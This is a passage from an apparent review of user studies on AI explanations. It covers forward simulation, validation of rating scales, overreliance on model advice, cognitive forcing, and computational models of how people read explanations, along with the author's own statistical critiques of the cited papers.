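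Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold, somewhere between 70 and 100 per cent, below which explanations stop helping, but a steady decline would produce much the same results. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points over the first step and 8.1 over the second, which left it so close to chance that it could hardly fall further.

Even with perfect highlighting, many people did not work out the rule. In the group with full overlap, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. With 70 or 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct highlighting therefore reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, instead of making everyone slightly worse. Some participants may never have understood what the highlighting was for. When asked what pattern the AI used, about one in nine participants across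 all four groups described only the coloured regions, not the curve.

Every group saw some highlighting, so the experiment can't show whether the poorer versions were useless or misleading. People who saw the poorer versions also had to learn the rule from displaced highlighting. If the researchers had trained everyone with correct highlighting and displaced it only in the test, they could have separated the difficulty of learning the rule from the difficulty of applying it.

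The result still matters to developers who choose between methods by their correctness scores. An improvement from 55 to 70 per cent would have helped these participants little or not at all. But most developers estimate correctness by altering the input and seeing how the model's output changes, and nobody knows how those scores correspond to overlap on a curve.

### When ratings followed accuracy

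When participants in the same experiment rated the explanations, 59 per cent of those with full overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40 per cent of those with 70 per cent overlap and 37 per cent of those with 55 per cent overlap, although these two groups had barely done better than guessing.

Baer and colleagues then checked whether people who gave higher ratings also predicted better. They did in the group that saw fully correct highlighting, though the correlations were modest, between 0.28 and 0.43 for the five questions. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. The researchers suggest that ratings may be least informative where they would matter most.

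For the two lowest groups, there is a duller explanation. When people guess on 20 questions, their scores differ by luck alone, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.112, or 11.2 percentage points

The actual standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5 points, so most of the variation in these groups was probably luck, which no rating could have predicted. The group with 85 per cent overlap is more informative because its scores varied by much more than luck would explain. Most of its ratings were still almost unrelated to accuracy.

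### Good predictions and wrong descriptions

Among the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct highlighting, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Luck can't explain the success of the 11 who didn't describe the right pattern, since someone who guesses will get 16 or more right out of 20 only about six times in 1,000.

These people may have known more than they could put into words, because abstract curves are hard to describe. Or they may have used a different rule that usually gave the right answer. A researcher can't tell which from one written answer, but could with well-chosen test cases. If a participant says that class A curves slope upwards, the researcher can show her a curve that slopes downwards and has a peak in the highlighted stretch. If she really uses the slope, she will get it wrong.

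Forward simulation, or predicting a model's output, is not sufficient for understanding if understanding includes knowing what the rule is. Some people may predict well merely by reading the explanation skilfully.

Whether forward simulation is necessary depends on the model. Baer and colleagues call it a minimal requirement because explanations that don't help people predict a simple system under controlled conditions are unlikely to help them make decisions in practice. That is reasonable for a fixed rule about peaks and valleys. Even with such a rule, nine of the 17 people who described the right pattern with 85 per cent overlap got fewer than 16 predictions right. The highlighting may have led some of them to look in the wrong place even though they knew what to look for, but the researchers also warn that they counted a description as correct if it briefly mentioned "peaks".

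For other systems, requiring people to predict what the system will do is too strict. Schuff, Adel and Vu note in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) that a person can know exactly how a die works and still be unable to predict a throw. Chromik and colleagues doubt that people will ever predict complex models correctly. Partial knowledge can also be valuable without improving predictions much. An auditor who learns that a bank's model counts postcodes against applicants knows something important, even if she can't predict most of its decisions.

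### What a rating scale has to show

Researchers often write their own questions about trust or understanding and treat the answers as measurements. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure psychological qualities, requires evidence that the questions measure what they are supposed to. Baer and colleagues took their questions from a widely used scale of satisfaction with explanations, which they acknowledge lacks this evidence. Schuff and colleagues built a new scale to measure how predictable a system seems to its users, and their work illustrates what developing such a scale involves.

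The questions must first cover the right subject, and people must understand them. Schuff and colleagues began with 60 statements, and six experts judged how clear and relevant each one was. The researchers then asked 25 people to put the remaining statements into their own words and explain their answers. Some said they felt neutral but chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the researchers gave every point a verbal label. Six statements remained at the end, including "The system behaves in a predictable manner."

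A scale must also be *reliable*, meaning that its results should not depend heavily on random error. One common measure is Cronbach's α, which rises with the number of statements, k, and the average correlation between them, r̄. In its standardised form,

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄) = (6 × 0.804) / (1 + 5 × 0.804) ≈ 0.96

This is very high, and α was still 0.87 in a second study. But a high α shows only that the statements measure something in common, and statements that repeat one another will also produce it.

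A scale is *valid* if it measures the intended quality. Schuff and colleagues showed 200 people one of five versions of an imaginary program that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistently the program behaved. These differences explained about a quarter of the variation in ratings, which is good evidence that the scale responds to predictability.

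Finally, a new scale should be distinct from existing ones. In the second study, another 200 people used a program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Their ratings of its predictability correlated at 0.56 with their trust in it and at 0.86 with SIPA, an older scale of how transparent, understandable and predictable a system seems. Schuff and colleagues argue that the new scale is distinct from SIPA because 0.86 is lower than the average correlation among its own three parts, 0.89.

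That comparison is unfair, because the 0.89 comes from the first study, where people answered more consistently. Random error makes any two scales look less alike than they are. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

0.856 / √(0.874 × 0.852) ≈ 0.99

By this rough estimate, the new scale and SIPA measured almost exactly the same thing in the second study. The same correction gives about 0.68 for trust, which seems to be a separate quality.

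### What people who feel able to predict a system can do

Ratings of predictability had almost no correlation (0.05) with how well people predicted the review classifier. When Schuff and colleagues added randomness to the program, predictions became worse but ratings did not fall. When they showed the importance of each word with shading instead of a bar chart, ratings were higher but predictions were no better.

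They do report that higher ratings went with better predictions in a statistical model that adjusted for trust, SIPA scores and several other factors. In the same model, people with more trust made worse predictions. These results need replication, because a relationship that appears only after adjusting for closely related ratings can easily depend on which ratings the researchers include.

People noticed unpredictability in the shape program but not in the review classifier, and Schuff and colleagues suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth explains the difference. People can tell whether a restaurant review is positive, so participants may have mistaken their own opinion of a review for knowledge of what the program would do. They had no such opinion about whether an orange triangle belongs to class A. If this explanation is right, people will be most overconfident about AI systems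 that do familiar work.

### Reasons to keep the ratings

An objective test can't show whether people will want to use a system. Schuff and colleagues describe a study of university teaching in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt that they had learned less. Test scores would not have revealed why students might resist the better method. Similarly, computer users have preferred a slower way of entering data when it was no more than 20 per cent slower. An explanation that improves doctors' decisions in an experiment won't help in a hospital if doctors there find it too irritating to use. Buçinca and colleagues criticise ratings but accept that trust and preference may predict whether people pay attention to an AI system and follow its recommendations.

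The feeling of understanding may also affect when people stop looking for more information. In the loan study, the online participants could explore the explanations for ten minutes but stopped after an average of 3.8, while the supervised group took 9.8. The online participants worked unsupervised for a fixed payment, which probably explains some of the difference. But after the test questions, they still rated their understanding higher than the supervised group did (4.63 against 4.10), although they had answered slightly fewer correctly. Without both the ratings and the test, the researchers would not have known that the group that spent less time on the explanations was more satisfied with what it knew.

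## How explanations change whether people follow a model's advice

People often use a model as an adviser, deciding for themselves whether to accept the answer it recommends. A good explanation would produce appropriate reliance, which means following the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) distinguish overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from underreliance, which is rejecting right advice.

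### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose a model labels each of 100 mushrooms as poisonous or edible for a forager, and 70 of the labels are right. The table gives invented counts of what she does with and without explanations.

| | Followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (70 mushrooms) | 56 without, 63 with | 14 without, 7 with (underreliance) |
| Advice wrong (30 mushrooms) | 12 without, 19 with (overreliance) | 18 without, 11 with |

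With explanations she agrees with the model 82 times instead of 68, but she judges 74 mushrooms correctly either way. When there are only two possible answers,

accuracy = p × F(right) + (1 − p) × (1 − F(wrong))

where p is the model's accuracy, F(right) is the share of right advice she follows, and F(wrong) is the share of wrong advice she follows. Without explanations, that is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74.

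Her accuracy can also rise when her judgement hasn't improved. If explanations made her follow both right and wrong advice ten percentage points more often, she would gain seven correct answers and lose three. With a model that is right 95 times in 100, she would gain about nine. An explanation that merely persuades will therefore look helpful whenever the model is usually right, unless the researcher reports results for right and wrong advice separately.

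### Reasons that carry no information

An experiment in social psychology suggests that people sometimes respond to the form of a reason and ignore its content. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters asked 120 people at a university copying machine in New York to let them use it first. They gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), or one that didn't explain why they should go first ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

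| People who agreed | Small favour | Big favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Empty reason | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Real reason | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and her co-authors concluded that people grant small favours by habit when they hear anything phrased as a reason, but think about the reason when the favour is large enough to inconvenience them. Popular accounts often leave out the finding about larger favours.

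The evidence is weak even for small favours, where 14 people agreed when given the empty reason, compared with nine when given no reason. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculated in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that this difference of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14 points. The claim that the empty reason works better for small favours than for big ones also rests on a difference of 33 points, with a standard error of 19.

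*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), by the psychologist Valerie Folkes, reported two copier studies, with 42 and 96 people, that did not reproduce the result. In another of her studies, people agreed less often to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick", so they must have been listening. Folkes did not exactly match the original conditions and wording, and Langer and her co-authors replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". That is surely true, but a designer can't use it to predict whether people will be mindful in a given case.

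*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain it was. The other ten saw placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

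Nine of the ten people given placebo explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with all ten given real explanations and two of the ten given none. Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did. But even if the placebo had no effect, a split at least as uneven as four to zero would occur by chance about nine times in 100.

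The placebo explanation also had some content, since it told people they would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have believed this claim rather than responded to the word "because". There was no right choice of lunch, so the study shows at most that placebo explanations increase agreement, which is enough reason to include them as a control condition.

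Explanations that make little sense can reduce people's trust in a model. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to humans or did not. Those who saw the meaningless explanations underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had watched it work. People evidently pay some attention to an explanation's content, at least when it looks wrong.

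### Flats with too many bathrooms

Developers often assume that people who can see how a model works will know when to trust it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, and people saw either its predictions alone or its weights as well. All four versions predicted the same price for almost every flat, so only the presentation differed.

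In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of 12 flats, and most of these people had a model's help. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The people who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-feature model with hidden weights. They should have followed it more, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary flats.

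The last two flats were unusual. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

A second experiment, with prices divided by ten, gave much the same results, and two more suggest a reason. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model. The researchers then calculated a standard measure of how far advice changes someone's mind:

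weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who raises their estimate from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after the model predicts $1.4 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, people gave about the same weight to the simple visible model as to the complex hidden one. But those who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth experiment, a note saying that a flat was unusual almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. The researchers suspect that the weights had overloaded people, so they missed the unusual number of bathrooms.

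The finding about mistakes is based on only two flats. The researchers invented the one with three bathrooms, so it has no true price, and they call the model's prediction too high partly because people without a model gave lower estimates. The other flat had been on the market. People who saw the model's weights made worse estimates of its price in both of the first two experiments, though they did not stay reliably closer to the model's prediction. There is good evidence that seeing a simple model's weights doesn't help people catch its mistakes, but it is less certain that it usually makes them worse at catching them.

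### People and AI of similar accuracy

If an AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow its advice will improve their results, whether or not it helps them judge that advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies of AI explanations, and in all of them the AI was much more accurate than its users. In one, people detected fake reviews with 51 per cent accuracy on their own and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone would have scored 87 per cent.

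Bansal and his colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews, and gave a short written argument for the logic questions.

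People working alone got 82 per cent of the beer reviews right, and the AI got 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when people saw the AI's confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of its answer. The AI also helped in the other two tasks, but explanations again added no reliable benefit.

For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. For book reviews, people with explanations did better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes for themselves. Each of these results depends on few cases, since the AI was wrong about only eight of the 50 reviews in each set and seven of the 20 logic questions.

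The researchers also tried showing people an argument for the AI's second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they were not reliably more accurate, because someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer. For beer reviews, 70 per cent of people who saw expert-written explanations of this kind found the AI useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, but there was no matching gain in accuracy.

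### Too little thought

Dual-process theory offers one account of overreliance. It holds that people make most decisions quickly, by rules of thumb, and reason carefully only when something prompts them to. They may therefore take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent, without checking what the explanation says. If so, making people stop and think should reduce overreliance even when the explanation stays the same.

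Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this prediction with 199 people, who saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In some versions, its advice and explanation appeared immediately. Other versions used "cognitive forcing", a technique from medicine that interrupts quick decisions. These made people choose an answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

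| Identifying the ingredient | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the table implies that people's accuracy on the meals it got right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. People seem to have become more sceptical of all advice instead of better at recognising bad advice. They also rated the forcing versions as more complex.

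The experiment doesn't show that people used the extra time to study the explanations, because no group had cognitive forcing without explanations. In the version with a button, anyone who didn't click it could not follow bad advice, no matter how little they thought about the meal.

Another result fits poorly with the idea that people overrely because they avoid thinking. If they do, those who enjoy demanding thought, a trait called need for cognition, should overrely less. But when the researchers measured this trait, they found that people high in it followed wrong advice 77 per cent of the time when explanations appeared immediately, compared with 50 per cent for people low in it. Those low in the trait were no more accurate, because they made more mistakes of their own. Cognitive forcing reduced the rates to 57 and 37 per cent respectively, but only the drop among people high in the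 trait was statistically reliable.

### Too little reward for checking

Vasconcelos and her co-workers propose that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, and people should check more when mistakes have worse consequences. Many earlier explanations saved little effort. For instance, checking a written argument about a text can take as much work as reading the text.

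The researchers tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a route to that exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route didn't change overreliance in small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, and reduced it in the largest ones. They had also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes but didn't find one. When the AI gave the route in words ("left, up, right"), people overrelied more than with the highlighted route, and about as much as with no explanation. When the highlighting turned blue after the route crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

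These are the clearest demonstrations that explanations can reduce overreliance, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. If the user can see that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, they know the answer is right, however the AI found it. Feature scores for a loan application don't allow such a check. They may accurately show that income lowered the predicted risk, and the borrower may still default. An explanation can therefore describe the model correctly without giving the user a way to check its advice.

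The two accounts are hard to separate because they share many predictions. A bonus might reduce overreliance by changing how people weigh effort against benefits, or by prompting them to think carefully. Vasconcelos and her co-workers suggest that cognitive forcing also changes this trade-off. For example, someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway loses no time by thinking about the meal. But the effort account is more useful to designers because it predicts that explanations should work when they are quick to check and the task is slow to do.

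### First numbers and first impressions

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, even if the number is arbitrary. Psychologists call this anchoring, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues suspect that it explains why people with a model overestimated the prices of the unusual flats. Anchoring would also explain why making a first estimate without the model helped people correct the model's mistakes.

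Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, questions whether the term fits. He discusses experiments in which Rastogi and co-workers asked people to predict whether students would pass a class, and gave them recommendations from a model trained on student data. Unlike an arbitrary number, such a recommendation is evidence, so a sensible person should move towards it. Bias means moving further than the model's accuracy justifies. By that standard, when a model priced flats, people moved too little towards its price for ordinary flats and too far for unusual ones, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

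How much people rely on a model also depends on the order in which they see it succeed and fail. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* that people who saw an explainable system do well early on formed a more accurate picture of its abilities, but also relied on it too much. Someone can therefore understand what a system can do in general and still fail to notice when it goes wrong. Case order may also affect the results of user studies, since an experimenter who shows all the easy cases first may get different results from one who mixes them.

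### What the pooled studies show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with an AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, and expressed the difference as Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

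On average, people with an AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, and the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero. This doesn't show that people did worse with an AI than without one, although some popular accounts suggest it does. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where the researchers work, combinations did best where people alone outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating content.

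The average was not reliably different when the AI explained its advice. This agrees with what Bansal and his colleagues found, but their experiment is stronger evidence about explanations. The pooled comparison is mostly between different studies, and researchers may have added explanations to harder tasks or less accurate models. An average over all kinds of explanation could also hide a few that work, such as the highlighted mazes.

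A follow-up, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), argues that the design of the experiments was to blame, because most of them gave participants little chance to learn and so adapt how they worked with the AI. Feedback seems especially important for explanations, since people can't learn which ones accompany wrong answers unless they find out which answers were wrong. But feedback isn't always enough. Bansal and his co-workers told participants after every answer whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't help.

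### Explanations written by language models

In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned within a few rounds to match their reliance on a language model's advice to its accuracy, because they saw the right answer each time. True advice was no more persuasive than false advice, which suggests that people could not recognise wrong answers from the model's arguments. Users outside a laboratory seldom get such prompt corrections.

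Without feedback, a fluent explanation can mislead people. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research by Si and colleagues in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answers were wrong. It also warns of underreliance, describing people who kept rejecting correct predictions despite the explanations.

Links to sources seem to help people more than explanations do. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources made them more likely to reject wrong answers. The effort account predicts this if the source states the answer plainly, because the reader can then check it quickly. A paragraph of reasoning gives her more to read and may leave her with nothing to check it against. But in the same experiment, both explanations and sources made people less willing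 to ask follow-up questions.

Another approach is to have the model argue for more than one answer. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants estimated how likely a language model's guess was to be right, before and after interacting with the model. Some also read arguments the model had written for each of the two possible answers. The researchers measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of the probability that the guess is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. The average change towards the guess was 1.60 without the arguments and 1.07 with them. Someone who began at 50 per cent would end at about 83 per cent without the arguments and 74 per cent with them.

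People who read both arguments were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that analysis. The experiment gave no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone. How much such scepticism helps depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the arguments led people to reject an extra 20 per cent of wrong guesses and an extra 5 per cent of right ones. Over 100 guesses from a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, they would avoid six errors and make 3.5 new ones, but if the model were right 95 per cent of the time, they would avoid one error and make nearly five new ones.

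## Computational models of how people read explanations

The biases that Kliegr and colleagues list can explain a preference for either longer or shorter rules, so neither result would count against the list. A computational model of the reader is easier to refute because it makes numerical predictions. It specifies what the reader notices, remembers and calculates, and uses this to predict how she will respond to a given case and explanation, such as a 64 per cent chance that she will answer "poisonous". Researchers can compare that number with what people do.

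### A reader who remembers past cases

Rawshan and colleagues built CoAX to predict how people do forward simulation with tables of data. Each case has five attributes, and the reader says which of two labels an AI system gave it. Some readers get no explanation. Some see importance scores, which show how much each attribute supported the AI's answer but not which answer that was. Others see feature attributions, which use red and blue bars to show which label each attribute favoured.

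CoAX relies on instance-based learning, a theory in which people decide by recalling similar cases. According to *Applying Generative Artificial Intelligence to cognitive models of decision making*, it grew out of ACT-R, the psychological model behind the cognitive tutors of the 1990s. CoAX uses three formulas:

A = −λ ln(Δt)

S = exp(−αd + A)

Pr(label) = sum of S for recalled cases with that label / sum of S for all recalled cases

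The activation of a past case, A, falls with the time Δt since the reader saw it. The decay rate λ is fixed at 0.5, so a case loses half its weight when it becomes four times as old. d is the difference between the old case and the new one, and α sets how strongly that difference counts. The reader recalls a case only if its activation reaches a threshold, ρ.

Suppose a reader has to say whether the AI rated a wine as high or low quality, and has seen three similar wines. The figures are invented, with α = 10, ρ = −1.5 and time in arbitrary units.

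| Earlier wine | AI's label | d | Δt | A | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Low | 0 | 25 | −1.61 | Not recalled |
| Second | Low | 0.05 | 16 | −1.39 | 0.152 |
| Third | High | 0.10 | 4 | −0.69 | 0.184 |

The chance that she answers "high" is 0.184 / (0.184 + 0.152), or 55 per cent. The first wine matched the new one exactly, but she has forgotten it. If she had remembered it, its weight would have been 0.2 and the chance of "high" would have fallen to 34 per cent.

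Other models of this kind add random noise to the activation, as in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*. CoAX leaves the noise out, so a case whose activation drops below the threshold is never recalled again.

### What people do with the scores

To find out what else readers do, Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud. Without explanations, the students picked a few attributes that seemed to matter in general and compared cases on those. When shown importance scores, some concentrated on the attributes that scored highest in the current case. Others decided from memory which label each attribute favoured, then added up the scores.

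A few students looked for patterns in the scores alone, for example by choosing one label whenever vinegar mattered more than alcohol. This is a mistake because alcohol can be important in both strong and weak wines, for opposite reasons. All the students who saw attributions added up the bars, at least roughly.

CoAX has a version of the reader for each strategy. For adding up, the formula is

Pr(label 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ζT)), where T = Σ aᵣyᵣ

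Here aᵣ is the size of attribute r's score, yᵣ is +1 if the attribute favours label 1 and −1 if it favours label 2, and ζ is the reader's sensitivity to the total. Suppose alcohol favours "high" by 0.5, while sulphates favour "low" by 0.2 and vinegar by 0.1. The total is 0.2, and with ζ at 2.8, about the average the researchers later estimated, the reader answers "high" 64 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that she sees only importance scores. Sulphates and vinegar score zero, because they counted against the AI's answer of "high", and alcohol still scores 0.5. If she remembers that alcohol favours "high", she gives that answer 80 per cent of the time. If she misremembers it as favouring "low", the total becomes −0.5 and the chance of "high" drops to 20 per cent. Hiding the directions should therefore do most harm when a reader misremembers the direction of an attribute with a large score.

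### Testing CoAX on 335 people

Rawshan and colleagues then collected predictions from 335 people online, after excluding another 165 who failed questions about the display. Each participant worked with one of three datasets (incomes, forest types or wines) and one kind of explanation. In each of two sessions, they had ten practice cases with feedback, then 18 test cases with the explanation and 18 without it. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, first for people and then for simulated participants.

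| Explanation | Incomes | Forests | Wines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 / 61 | 58 / 56 | 61 / 65 |
| Importance, on screen | 80 / 77 | 62 / 65 | 65 / 66 |
| Importance, removed | 74 / 69 | 59 / 58 | 69 / 69 |
| Attribution, on screen | 86 / 79 | 95 / 96 | 84 / 81 |
| Attribution, removed | 80 / 73 | 57 / 56 | 67 / 68 |

The simulated results are close to the human results, though the simulation underestimates them in every row for incomes. The researchers had estimated the simulated participants' strategies and settings from these same people, so the match shows that CoAX can reproduce the results, which is easier than predicting them in advance.

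The human results also need careful reading, because anyone could work out the AI's answer by adding the bars while the attributions were on the screen, one of the leaks Hase and Bansal warned about. For forests, accuracy fell from 95 to 57 per cent when the bars disappeared, about the same as for people who had never seen an explanation. Rawshan and colleagues report a general trend for people trained with explanations to do better even after losing them, but their own significance tests support this in only one of six comparisons (importance scores for wines).

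### Does CoAX fit better than other models?

The researchers compared CoAX with three ordinary machine learning models acting as stand-ins for each participant: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model and a small neural network. The first measure of fit was the average negative log-likelihood, −ln(p), where p is the probability that a model gave to the answer the person chose. Lower is better, and a coin toss scores 0.69. The second was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each adjustable setting:

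BIC = 2n × (average negative log-likelihood) + k ln(n)

Here n is the number of answers, 18 per session, and k is the number of settings. Lower values are again better. Each cell gives the negative log-likelihood followed by the BIC. The figures for the coin toss follow from the formulas, and the rest are from the paper.

| Model | No explanation | Importance | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAX | 0.47; 26.0 | 0.38; 25.8 | 0.31; 25.7 |
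| Decision tree | 0.61; 27.7 | 0.60; 27.4 | 0.58; 26.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.58; 26.7 | 0.59; 27.0 | 0.46; 22.3 |
| Neural network | 0.61; 27.7 | 0.60; 27.4 | 0.43; 21.3 |
| Coin toss | 0.69; 25.0 | 0.69; 25.0 | 0.69; 25.0 |

CoAX has the best likelihood in every column. Its BIC is better than those of the three machine learning models in the first two columns, but worse than two of them for attributions. The paper nevertheless bolds CoAX's attribution BIC of 25.7 as the best value.

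The printed BICs for CoAX are probably wrong. The other models' values match the formula with two settings each. Every CoAX strategy has three settings, which would give about 25.6, 22.4 and 19.8 and put CoAX first among the four fitted models in every column. The printed 25.7 for attributions would require five settings. The printed values are also worse than random choice would give, which shouldn't be possible, because the researchers chose the strategy with the lowest BIC for each session and random choice was one of the options. Someone with the data would have to recalculate them.

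Even a corrected BIC would be a weak test, because it does not adjust for choosing among several strategies after seeing a person's 18 answers. Fitting CoAX to each person's first session and predicting the second would be more convincing.

A model of random choice best fit 14.2 per cent of participants. Some had probably stopped trying, but this group could also include people who used a strategy that none of the 20 students had mentioned.

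If the classification of the other sessions is roughly right, people often ignored the importance scores on the screen. Between 22 and 35 per cent of sessions, depending on the data, best fitted the strategy of someone who had no explanation. A designer who saw only the low accuracy would not know this, and might try to improve the importance scores before getting people to use them.

*Rules or Weights?*, from the same laboratory, extended the approach to decision rules, with a think-aloud study of 24 people and a main experiment with 340. Its simulated reader chooses a strategy by weighing the chance of being right against the time the strategy takes. Weights helped people most with wines, where the attributes had roughly additive effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where they didn't. But people found rules harder to apply from memory than with the rules in front of them, which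 matters if users are supposed to learn a rule for later use.

### Comparing an explanation with one's own

CoAX readers start with no opinion about the AI and learn from cases, whereas Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, start from what people already believe. They studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. In their theory, people first assume that the AI will classify an image as they would. They then compare the AI's map with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and shift their prediction towards labels whose maps are more similar to the AI's.

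The theory expresses this with Bayes' theorem. For two labels, it reduces to

odds after the map = odds before × exp[λ(s₁ − s₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the similarities between the AI's map and the maps people would draw for labels 1 and 2. The only adjustable number is λ (unrelated to the decay rate in CoAX), which sets how quickly people discount a map as it departs from their own. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI called an image a quill and a 70 per cent chance that it said toaster. The map has a similarity of 0.8 to her quill map and 0.3 to her toaster map. With λ at 5, the odds of "quill" rise from 0.43 to about 5.2, which is a probability of 84 per cent.

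The researchers measured each part separately, using 89 images, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. To establish the starting odds, 41 people guessed the AI's label without seeing its maps. Two other groups, of 65 and 72 people, drew the regions they thought were important for the correct label or for the alternative. Another 46 people saw the AI's maps and guessed its label.

When guessing the AI's label without maps, people chose the correct label 73 per cent of the time, which is consistent with expecting the AI to see what they saw. The maps raised the accuracy of people's guesses by about 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong and did not help when it was right. Across the images, the theory's predictions correlated with people's guesses at 0.86. The maps made guesses less accurate for 33 images, and the theory predicted both the improvements and the declines.

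This is a stricter test than the one CoAX passed. When the researchers compared versions of the theory, they made predictions for each image with λ set using the other 88. The full theory beat a version that ignored the maps and two that replaced its psychological assumptions about similarity. The correlation of 0.86 is less impressive than it looks because it partly reflects people's starting beliefs, which the researchers measured rather than predicted.

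The drawings are a weaker part of the evidence. The researchers excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew maps for the correct label, mostly because their drawings differed too much from everyone else's. The instructions also differed between the groups. For the correct label, people had to enclose the object, while for the alternative they had to enclose what they believed "the robot attended to". The theory may therefore describe only how people compare a map with the outline of an object, rather than with their own explanation.

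It also needs drawings from dozens of people for every new image, so using it to avoid a user study still takes a lot of work. But the idea that readers project their own judgement onto the AI fits other evidence, such as the drink-driving experiments in which people predicted that an app would give sensible answers just after it had given them 16 wrong ones. CoAX can't reproduce that behaviour because the readers it models have no prior knowledge of the subject.

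### Language models as participants

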